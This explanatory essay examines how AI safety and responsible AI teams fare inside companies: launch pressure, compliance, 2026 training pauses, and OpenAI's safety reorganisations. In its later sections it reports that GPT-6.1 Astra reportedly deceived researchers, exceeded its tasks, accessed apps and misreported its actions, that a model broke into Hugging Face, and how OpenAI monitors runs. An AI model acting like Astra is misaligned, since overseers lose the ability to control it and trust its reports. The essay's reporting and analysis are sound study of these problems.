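*Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* proposes that every organisation using AI should have people with safety skills. Its main argument comes from the engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that accidents in complex systems come mainly from poor control over how the parts interact, and that those interactions fully exist only once the system is running. The bank's supplier might have tested its agent with online shops, where a quick refund is usually the right answer, but the same agent and model are more dangerous in a bank.

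The essay adds safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's idea that organisations under pressure to save money and effort drift towards danger without anyone deciding to. A manager pleased with the refund agent might raise its limit from $500 to $1,000, and a few months later stop reading its logs. The company that trained the model probably wouldn't notice either change, and the bank would resent any attempt to interfere.

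The practitioner would scale the safety function to the number of people a system affects. A system that affects fewer than 1,000 people a week would need only one part-time owner with the authority to stop it. One that affects between 1,000 and a million, as the refund agent would, would need a named function with full-time staff, organised on the three lines model. Above a million, the three lines would also have to be fully independent. Existing governance, risk and compliance teams could be the first owners if they learned the technical skills. Much of the work would then be done by an ordinary risk function with a wider range of knowledge.

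The evidence that such staff help is weaker than the argument for them. The essay cites a 2026 survey by the communications company Sinch, in which 74% of organisations using AI agents to communicate with customers had shut down or withdrawn one. Among those with fully mature governance, the figure was 81%. The practitioner interprets this as a sign that better-governed companies notice more failures, which is plausible. But they may also use more agents or riskier ones, or call their governance mature because a failure forced them to improve it.

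The essay also says that companies lack funded jobs rather than suitable people, citing training programmes such as MATS that reject more than nine in ten applicants. But some of those applicants may not be ready, and those who hoped to do alignment research may not want to test refund software. The job is also not yet settled. In September 2026, Casovan set out in *AI Governance Skills Framework* to define what AI governance staff do, and was still asking whether every organisation needs an AI governance manager.

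A bank's safety staff can do little about some dangers. If a model can help a terrorist make a biological weapon, the bank can make sure nobody uses its refund agent to do so, but the terrorist can use the model elsewhere. The practitioner concedes that work on mass-casualty risks has to happen at the companies that train the models, because a buyer's precautions could not undo such an event. A buyer that finds something alarming can usually complain or stop using the model, but cannot retrain it.

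The two groups face different dangers, so attention to one set can come at the expense of the other. Casovan, in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, insists that people who buy and use AI also shape how it develops, and reports a concern that fear of catastrophe can overshadow the problems of AI already in use. Safety staff at a bank would work on those existing problems, so they and a frontier company's safety team could not replace each other.

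### What responsible AI teams can change

Even if the bank hires a specialist who runs the test and finds that the agent misses most of the fraud, the complaints department may still want to start on Monday. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer studied what happens to findings like this at technology companies with responsible AI teams in *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024). Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight American companies or had done so in the previous three years. Most were engineers or product and project managers. Five of the companies sold mainly to businesses and three ran social media platforms.

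The participants had far more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. A product team loses little when somebody measures how often its model insults a particular group, but a fix may delay the launch or remove a feature the team wants to sell. One ethics team got a fairness measure built into the system its company used to compare versions of a product, but a participant said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another."

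Formal procedures helped, but not reliably. At companies with established ethics work, product teams had to submit documents and pass several reviews before a release, as they already did for privacy and security. Yet an applied scientist at one such company recalled the message when a major launch was three months away: "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The same scientist described a dispute over a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive requests and answers, but the product team kept the disputed feature and accepted more cautious settings elsewhere.

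Not all participants objected to this arrangement. Several thought their job was to supply accurate information, and that product managers were better placed to weigh it against usefulness and cost. Company lawyers often see their role similarly, but a product manager who ignores their advice may have to defend that decision in court.

Legal requirements were the ethics teams' most effective argument. One participant said that a lawyer who called something a regulatory requirement could "override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Ethics teams also presented ethical problems as product faults, since customers dislike a chatbot that invents facts or abuses them. During a public crisis, ethics teams could briefly impose fixes that product teams would normally resist, and some of this work outlasted the crisis.

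Using these arguments changed what the teams worked on. One participant had been working on making AI decisions easier to explain until the team moved to legal compliance, and felt that the team was now serving the company rather than its users. An engineer who wanted to promote local civic news met resistance because too few users would see it. A manager working on fairness said it was virtually impossible to get a fix made if it hurt the product and the company faced no near-term legal risk.

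The study's 26 interviewees cannot represent a whole profession, and the product managers they argued with might describe some of these events differently. The interviews also took place during a period of layoffs, before the EU's AI Act became law. Ahlawat and colleagues excluded legal and policy staff, as well as researchers who had no contact with products, so the study is much better evidence about responsible AI teams in 2023 than about safety teams at frontier AI companies today.

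A more recent survey suggests that many companies still do not fully carry out their procedures. O'Bannon (2026), in *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI*, reports on a survey of 525 American professionals by the audit firm Schellman. Three-quarters believed their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit, but only 27% called its governance programme fully mature. Full maturity is a stricter standard than passing an audit, and Schellman sells audits, so the gap may look more alarming than it is.

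### The precedent of corporate privacy

Sociologists call a gap between an organisation's stated policies and what it does "decoupling". Corporate privacy work is a useful place to look for it because companies hired privacy officers long before they hired AI ethics teams. Ahlawat and colleagues draw on the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who argues that technology companies keep their privacy staff away from important product decisions. The staff produce a lot of documentation, which makes the company look compliant but gives customers weak protection.

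Vague laws make this easier. European privacy law requires a company to justify its use of personal data on at least one of six grounds, including the company's own "legitimate interests". Since the law gives little detail about what those interests include, the company's lawyers and compliance staff are the first to interpret the phrase, and they have good reason to interpret it in the company's favor.

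Their interpretation can later influence the courts. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described this in American discrimination law, and Waldman applies it to privacy. Judges first mention that a company has a policy or a review process, then treat this as relevant to whether the company obeyed the law, and may eventually accept it as proof of compliance. A company can then satisfy the law with a procedure it designed itself, whether or not the procedure protects anyone.

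The same could happen at the invented bank. Suppose that after discovering the missed fraud, it requires a person to approve every refund and gives the job to one employee. If that employee has 600 refunds to review in an eight-hour day, each gets 48 seconds. The bank's records would show human oversight of every refund, and an auditor who read only the records would be satisfied.

Two surveys seem to fit Waldman's argument. In IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024*, 91% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their organisation could comply with privacy rules. In a 2026 survey by ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security staff, only 43% were confident that their organisation could keep its sensitive data private. The surveys asked different people different questions in different years, so they don't show that companies can comply without protecting people's data.

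Waldman takes the pessimistic view, but Ahlawat and colleagues cite earlier research by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who found privacy officers changing how their companies behaved through internal audits and dedicated engineering teams. Documents can also be necessary for protection, since a company can't reliably delete a customer's data without knowing where it is stored. Several people in the 2023 interviews could not properly investigate their company's models because the original developers had left and nobody fully understood how the models worked.

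### What safety work gains and loses as compliance

A specialist at the bank who could cite a law would have a much better chance of delaying the refund agent. Legal backing may also make a team less dependent on a friendly executive to survive. One participant in Ahlawat and colleagues' study said the work of AI ethics teams could be "wiped out overnight". But legal duties do not guarantee a large staff. The median privacy team in ISACA's 2026 survey had five people, down from eight a year earlier, although privacy laws still applied.

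The main drawback is that a compliance officer checks whether the company has followed the rules, while a good safety researcher also looks for dangers that no rule mentions. If the researcher's budget and influence come from legal requirements, looking for those other dangers becomes hard to justify. A frontier safety team might finish every test in its company's legal framework and have no time left to investigate odd behaviour that a tester noticed on the last day.

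A review can also miss changes made after it. Zweifel-Keegan observes in *A view from DC* that laws such as California's SB 53 treat a model as a finished object that people can review at set points. The refund agent could have passed a review in March and become dangerous in June, when a manager changed its instructions.

More specific laws would help with some of this. Ahlawat and colleagues want legislators to set standards for results as well as procedures, with meaningful penalties and more support for outside auditors. Such a standard is easy to imagine for the refund agent, which might have to pass on at least 48 of the 50 fraud cases in a test. For a frontier model, experts may not agree on which test to use or what score would be safe, and the test might be out of date by the time they did. Legislators can avoid this problem by letting companies write their own standards, as SB 53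 and the EU's code of practice largely do, but that lets companies decide what compliance means, which worries Waldman.

A cheaper remedy, suggested by Ahlawat and colleagues, is for ethics teams to count how often a measure crosses its threshold and the company approves the change anyway. If a bank's specialists object to ten launches in a year and all ten go ahead unchanged, the directors have reason to ask whether the review has any effect, even if every form is complete.

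A company could also split the work, with compliance staff running the tests the law requires and a smaller group looking for problems that no rule covers. The smaller group would be more likely to find the missed fraud, but it would have no law to cite when it asked the complaints department to wait.

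## How launch deadlines weigh against safety work

A department can accept that an AI product has a fault and still release it on time. For instance, the hypothetical bank's complaints department may have promised senior managers that the refund agent will start on Monday.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied how such promises affect people whose job is to prevent harm. The lead researcher interviewed 25 people by video for 30 to 70 minutes each, and the team spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars. Most interviewees worked, or had worked, on responsible AI at companies with about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees. Four others worked in machine learning without specialising in ethics.

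The study covers responsible AI teams, so it is only indirect evidence about people who test frontier models for catastrophic risks. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who agreed may have had more complaints than most, but people with the worst experiences may also have been the most afraid to talk. Four participants refused to be recorded.

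### Dates, budgets and promotions

The interviewees found most product teams agreeable, and some were pleasantly surprised by how warmly colleagues received them. They met resistance when a recommendation would take time to carry out. Sam, who had worked at a big technology company (all the names are pseudonyms), recalled the typical answer as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Senior leaders had set the launch dates, partly to beat investors' expectations, so even an engineer who agreed with Sam couldn't change the dates.

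Product managers controlled most of what happened before the launch date. A fairness check might need a new dataset, people to relabel an old one, or a few days of an engineer's time. If the company had set no money aside for this, the ethics worker had to persuade the product manager to pay for it out of the product's budget, whereas a bank's internal auditors do not have to ask the mortgage department to pay for an audit. In that case, the product manager was deciding whether to fund a check that would delay their own launch if the result was bad.

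A more senior manager could have overruled the product manager but had little to gain by it. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would speak up for a team that got in the way of somebody's launch.

Promotion incentives also discouraged safety work. The companies judged their teams by "North Star" metrics, a few headline figures such as revenue or monthly users. An engineer who spent two weeks on a fairness problem had two weeks less to improve those figures. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, said that quarterly goals got in the way however much people wanted to do a good job. Someone had told him that everything would change if the chief executive made ethics one of the North Star metrics.

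Product teams also tended to ask for advice late, after training a model and shortly before releasing it. By then even a modest change could delay the launch. Gabriel, an ethics worker, thought earlier contact would remove most of the anger, and wondered why teams waited so long. They may have waited because an early review would certainly take time, whereas by putting it off they might avoid it altogether. Interviewees who joined projects at the design stage reported better experiences, because their suggestions could still change what the team built.

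Without formal authority, ethics staff relied on knowing the right people, and companies kept moving those people around. James, a doctoral student, had three bosses during a three-month internship. When a friendly manager moves to another department, a compliance officer can still cite the rules, but an ethics worker may have to start again with someone new.

Some interviewees made more progress by changing how they talked. Kate rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and offered to help them make a better product. Ahlawat and colleagues also heard about this tactic. It helps little when a feature should not use AI at all, a situation several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had seen.

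### Proving that a harm would have happened

James's team studied whether its company should slow its products down to make them more responsible. The company made money from user engagement, so the team had to show that not slowing down would cost more than slowing down. James saw no evidence that concrete while he was there, and compared finding it to predicting the future. The company's data systems were also not set up to find it. Ali and colleagues conclude that without such proof, the company kept putting engagement first.

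Even with excellent data, it would be hard to show that a particular launch delay was worthwhile. Suppose a company delays 100 launches by two weeks, each to fix a fault with a 2% chance of causing serious harm. On average, it prevents two serious incidents and gives up 200 weeks of sales. The lost sales appear in the accounts, but nobody can say which launches would have gone wrong. Each product manager can truthfully say that the delay to their launch was probably unnecessary.

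A manager who never looks for faults may also appear to run a safer department than one who does. Siva, a director at a large technology company, told the researchers that he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that the company was well managed, so ethical problems rarely surfaced. But academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

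Company lawyers have a milder version of this problem. Nobody sees the lawsuit that a good contract prevented, but a lawyer can usually point to a competitor that signed a bad contract and say what it paid. A frontier safety team that wants to delay a launch because of a catastrophic risk has no such example. If its company demands the kind of proof that James's company did, the team will nearly always fail to get the delay.

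The interviews suggest that this burden often falls on individuals. Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work, partly because he expected to be the one who would have to tell a team to cancel a launch at the last moment. He had no protection from retaliation and thought he wasn't senior enough to make such a decision. Sam said loudly calling for "more brakes" was risky because the company's process had no place for it.

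### Shortened tests and a disputed review

Frontier AI companies have given safety teams a role in the launch process, with thresholds, committees and reports. But much of the testing has to fit between the end of a model's training and its launch. If training finishes late and the launch date stays the same, the testers have less time.

In May 2024, OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported two months later that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One employee said the company had basically failed at the process. A member of the testing team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted it was not the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been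 stressful for its teams.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and one of them said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing. Former staff also complained that the company often tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. OpenAI replied that the versions were basically identical and that automation had made its tests more efficient.

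The reply about automation has some merit, since a program can put 10,000 questions to a model overnight, which would take a person weeks. Automation is less helpful to a virologist who needs to try an approach, think about why it failed and come back with a better one. Both newspapers also relied heavily on unnamed sources. Still, if a company releases a major model about every 110 days, as Gomez and colleagues found, testing each one for six months would mean starting on the next before finishing the last, so a safety team that wants that much time is in effect asking the company to release fewer models.

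A company can also skip a review altogether. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal described a 2023 dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, had to go through the joint safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft used to review models before release. According to Hagey, Sam Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said it did not. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman that.

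Hagey also reported that Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one of them. Around the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and nobody told OpenAI's directors.

The GPT-4 Turbo exchange reached the directors in a file of complaints that Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, had assembled against Altman, so the selection of events was not neutral. A law firm that later investigated Altman's dismissal concluded that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But if Hagey's account is right, a claim about what the lawyers had said was apparently a good enough reason to skip the safety board. A large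 company would probably not skip legal review because its safety team had said it was unnecessary, which suggests that the legal department had higher standing than the safety team.

### Learning from failures

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches before leaving the company in 2026 after three and a half years. In an October essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the fault lay in the company's whole way of working. Under what it calls "iterative deployment", OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's claim that this method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", which he said grow as the systems become more capable.

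Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* that Robinson called his colleagues smart and hard-working but thought people who sprint from one launch to the next cannot take enough care. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which plan slowly and have several layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

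The case for gradual release begins with the limits of testing. If a fault appears once in every 100,000 conversations, a team that tries 10,000 conversations before the launch will miss it about nine times out of ten. If the public then has ten million conversations a day, the fault will appear about 100 times on the first day, and the company can start to fix it. Users also think of uses and abuses that no tester would.

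Altman made a broader version of this argument in a 2023 essay. He argued that a gradual transition gives the public and governments time to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it. If a company instead kept its models secret for years and then released a very powerful one, everyone would have to get everything right on the first try. On this view, releasing models gradually means accepting smaller failures now to avoid a larger one later.

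This argument is strong as long as the failures are small enough to recover from and somebody notices them in time. A chatbot that gives bad tax advice meets both conditions. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon may meet neither, because its developer might learn of the fault only after people have died. Robinson and the defenders of gradual release could therefore both be right, but about different dangers.

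Gradual release also doesn't protect against a model that does damage before its release, as the one that broke into Hugging Face did. Robinson cited that breach as an example. OpenAI has since explained that its monitoring had concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. It extended the monitoring after the breach. Robinson objects to this pattern of adding safeguards after a failure.

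OpenAI responded to Robinson by telling Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. A spokesperson also said that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). The reply does not really address Robinson's argument, since a company that learns only from its failures would also keep improving its safeguards. The statement about holding back models is more relevant, because OpenAI had done so that same week.

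In late September, OpenAI cancelled its planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests raised doubts about whether the model would stay within its authorised limits and report its own actions accurately. The company confirmed this in Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). The tests found the fault before any customer did, so Robinson's "guarantees" is too strong as a description of everything OpenAI does. However, one cancelled launch doesn't show that its tests usually catch such faults in time.

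Frontier AI companies replace their models too often for engineers to learn how each one fails, as they can with a reactor. Robinson could answer that this is a reason to replace the models less often.

### Who decided on the pauses of 2026

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was one of several occasions in 2026 when a frontier company put caution ahead of speed. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had gone beyond the tasks they gave it. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said publicly that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). That suggests the safety staff's findings mattered, but it does not show whether Jain could have stopped the launch if Altman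 had wanted it to go ahead.

The cancellation may also have been easier than most, because a product manager could have opposed the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra for purely commercial reasons. Customers pay for an agent that can work without supervision, and few would want one that exceeded its instructions and then misreported what it had done. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, which it had launched earlier in September.

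OpenAI's pause in August is a better test because it interrupted the development of new models. News reports tended to link the pause to a "Critical" rating for hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), for example, states that the company had determined that its unreleased Astra model presented a Critical risk. But in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

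OpenAI immediately stopped any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI attributed the pause to both the preliminary evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra had played no part. It had not yet confirmed a Critical rating when the pause began.

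OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach specifically. But Mia Glaese, a senior OpenAI researcher, said that everything the company was doing was meant to prevent a repeat, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*. The pause is another example of OpenAI learning from a failure if the breach was the main cause, but if the main cause was the evidence about Astra, the company acted on a warning before any harm occurred.

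A rule made in advance may have helped. Fortune reports that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold to work out further safeguards. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023, long before Astra had a launch date. People agree more easily on when to stop before a launch is at stake. When a model nears the threshold, those who want to continue have to argue against a published promise, whereas James's team had to argue against the company's usual practice. OpenAI's leaders could still have decided that the evidence was too weak to trigger the promise.

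OpenAI said the pause was very expensive and delayed its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. But it released GPT-6 Astra the following month, so its customers did not wait long.

OpenAI's two August statements use "we" throughout and do not name the person or committee that decided on the two-week pause. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether safety staff had to fight for it or Altman proposed it.

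One of the new rules gives some power to the staff on duty. When the monitoring system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. By contrast, the companies that Ali and colleagues studied usually went ahead with a launch when there was doubt. But the rule covers a model's behavior during a run, and it would be much harder to apply to a launch, where the disagreement is often about what the test results mean.

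On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic moved the start from November to January because it had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide. It wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft.

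Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. If so, Anthropic acted without the kind of failure that preceded OpenAI's pause. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company might extend the delay if necessary and that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. New shareholders would not normally welcome a later product.

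Amodei, too, wrote only that "we" had decided. The announcement contains no hint of a dispute between safety staff and people who wanted to start in November. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether outsiders could know that the pause was real, since Anthropic might just have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a false announcement this public. A third noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to alignment and safety, which would divert a lot of research effort just to keep up a pretence.

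The six-week delay may be a large competitive sacrifice for Anthropic but do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, it would be giving up about half its lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

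The two estimates are compatible. Anthropic's researchers can keep inventing better methods and running smaller experiments while they wait, so the next model may benefit from six more weeks of ideas when pretraining starts. The forecast also measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive, not what Anthropic does with the time. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if those capabilities arrive no later.

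Anthropic also announced a shorter delay that could slow AI development more than the one-time six-week delay, because it would apply to every new frontier model. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Safety staff would not need to argue for the wait before each launch, which might help those who struggle to win such arguments. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment for now.

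Amodei believes that caution can help a company compete as well as hurt it. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may well persuade companies to adopt practices that recruits admire and that cost little. It is less likely to persuade a company to delay a launch, since a company that misses a launch date may lose customers immediately.

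Many staff doubt that their companies can slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down by itself. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research across the industry, but did not ask their employers for later launch dates.

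## How safety teams lose resources, independence and staff

A company can hold back a model one year and weaken its safety team the next. Its leaders may fail to give the team resources they promised, put it under the people whose work it checks, move its members to other departments, leave its head without staff, or close it. OpenAI has the best-documented history of such changes, partly because many of its former employees have talked to journalists. Other companies may have treated their teams as badly with less publicity.

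### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. OpenAI warned that such systems might try to kill or enslave people, and admitted it did not know how to control them. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem over the next four years.

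Alignment researchers need computing power because they test many of their ideas by training and running models. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who said the team never received close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between, but senior managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. A New Yorker investigation in April 2026, which Tech Brew summarises, put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

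The promise was also vague. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. The team might have expected to use 20,000 of them throughout the four years, or 5,000 throughout, or only 1,000 to 2,000 for three years and far more in the fourth. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team which of these the company meant. A share of 1% to 2% would fit the last interpretation, but OpenAI closed the team before its first year was up. If the company had promised a figure for each quarter, the team could have shown early that it was not getting its share.

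Sutskever's position probably mattered too. As a director, he voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, and he never returned to work after Altman was reinstated as chief executive. Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough political standing to win arguments about computing power. Five of them thought the shortage got worse after the dispute, though another said the team had struggled from the start. When a general counsel falls out with a chief executive, the company usually replaces the general counsel because it still has contracts to sign and lawsuits to answer, but Superalignment had no such outside deadlines.

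Leike resigned in May 2024, within days of Sutskever. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggled for computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

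Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said they wanted to emphasize testing models under development over theoretical ways to make future models safe. This is a reasonable view, since people who work on an existing model find out sooner whether an idea is wrong. But "theoretical" is a rather poor description of Superalignment's work. The team's best-known paper reported experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, and the team wanted more chips to run more experiments.

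Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, rejects another possible explanation, that OpenAI had stopped needing the team. Salib argues that both leaders could easily have moved to well-paid work on making models more capable, and that ten months is a very short time to stop believing in a threat to humanity. The argument works better for Leike than for Sutskever, who had tried to remove the chief executive and might have had to leave whatever he thought about safety. It is also little evidence of how well the reassigned researchers did the work afterwards.

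*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring, which is not a fifth of the company's total computing power. Still, the overhead suggests that work like monitoring gets computing power most easily. Monitoring lets a company keep running models that it might otherwise have to pause, and its computing allocation grows automatically with the work it covers. Superalignment had to request chips every quarter to study systems that did not exist yet, and it competed with product teams for them.

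### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team studied whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024 after six years. His message to colleagues, reproduced in the newsletter Obsolete, also announced the end of the team. Its economic researchers would move to OpenAI's new chief economist, some projects would go to a new team called Mission Alignment, and the remaining staff would join other teams. Fortune (2024) noted that Brundage did not specify which ones.

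Brundage complained much less than Leike had. He thought it reasonable for a company to restrict what its researchers publish, but OpenAI's restrictions had become too much for him. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree. Obsolete speculates that he held back stronger criticism to avoid discouraging other safety-minded people from joining, but Brundage also said that OpenAI had offered to support his independent work.

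Splitting up a safety team can weaken its work even if everyone keeps a job. Suppose six people work full time on whether their company is ready for a more capable model, and the company moves them to six departments, where their new managers have other priorities. If each person can still spend one day a week on readiness, the company has the equivalent of just over one full-time employee on it instead of six, and nobody is responsible for combining their findings.

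Mission Alignment did not last long either. Altman announced the team in September 2024, with Joshua Achiam in charge, to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company transferred the team's seven employees to other teams in early 2026 and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. The team had inherited projects from AGI Readiness, and promoting a mission is quite different from Superalignment's technical research, although Gizmodo describes the team as an apparent successor to Superalignment. Any AGI Readiness projects still running in February 2026 had to move to another team for the second time in sixteen months.

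Seven people could not have stopped a launch by themselves, and a chief futurist can advise the chief executive. But an adviser without staff cannot run a test or spend a month checking somebody else's claim, and has to rely on busy colleagues for information. Achiam resigned in July, about five months after becoming chief futurist.

### Preparedness and the merger of 2026

The Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in late 2023, tested models for catastrophic risks. It had a clearer role than AGI Readiness because OpenAI's framework required the tests, but it still lost two leaders in under two years. In July 2024, OpenAI moved the head of the team, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role in spring 2025 to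 write code for a healthcare team.

In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had spread preparedness work across several teams and put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI later changed direction, hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead preparedness.

OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in July. Johannes Heidecke, who had run its safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and the company merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain took over from Heidecke on an interim basis and reported to Glaese. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

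The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this in a statement to The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026), saying that the research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The two accounts agree that different people now handle each risk, but differ on whether those people still form a team. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on AI that improves itself.

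This matters most for a model whose abilities are dangerous in combination. For example, a model might know too little biology to help a novice make a weapon, but be good enough at hacking to steal the missing instructions from a laboratory. A biologist and a security engineer could each truthfully report that their own test found nothing alarming. Jain may well make sure they compare results, but under the earlier arrangement that was the main job of a whole team.

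Executives outside safety were also leaving OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the longtime operating chief, the chief revenue officer, Altman's deputy and the head of ethics among the departures in about a month. One of Axios' sources called this a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. When so many executives are leaving, a safety leader's exit is fairly weak evidence that the company is turning against safety.

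What happened to each department after its leader left is better evidence. OpenAI named an outside replacement for its chief revenue officer, who left after less than a year, and kept the sales department together, but it broke up Leike's and Brundage's teams when they left. Heidecke's exit was more like the revenue officer's because someone took over his job, although the job now came under the head of research.

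### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Responsible AI teams at older technology companies had been through similar changes. Google's Ethical AI team belonged to the company's research division, whose managers could decide whether the team published criticism of models Google was building. In late 2020, they told Timnit Gebru, who led the team with Margaret Mitchell, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. Google said the paper overlooked relevant research. Gebru left during the dispute, and Google dismissed Mitchell two months later.

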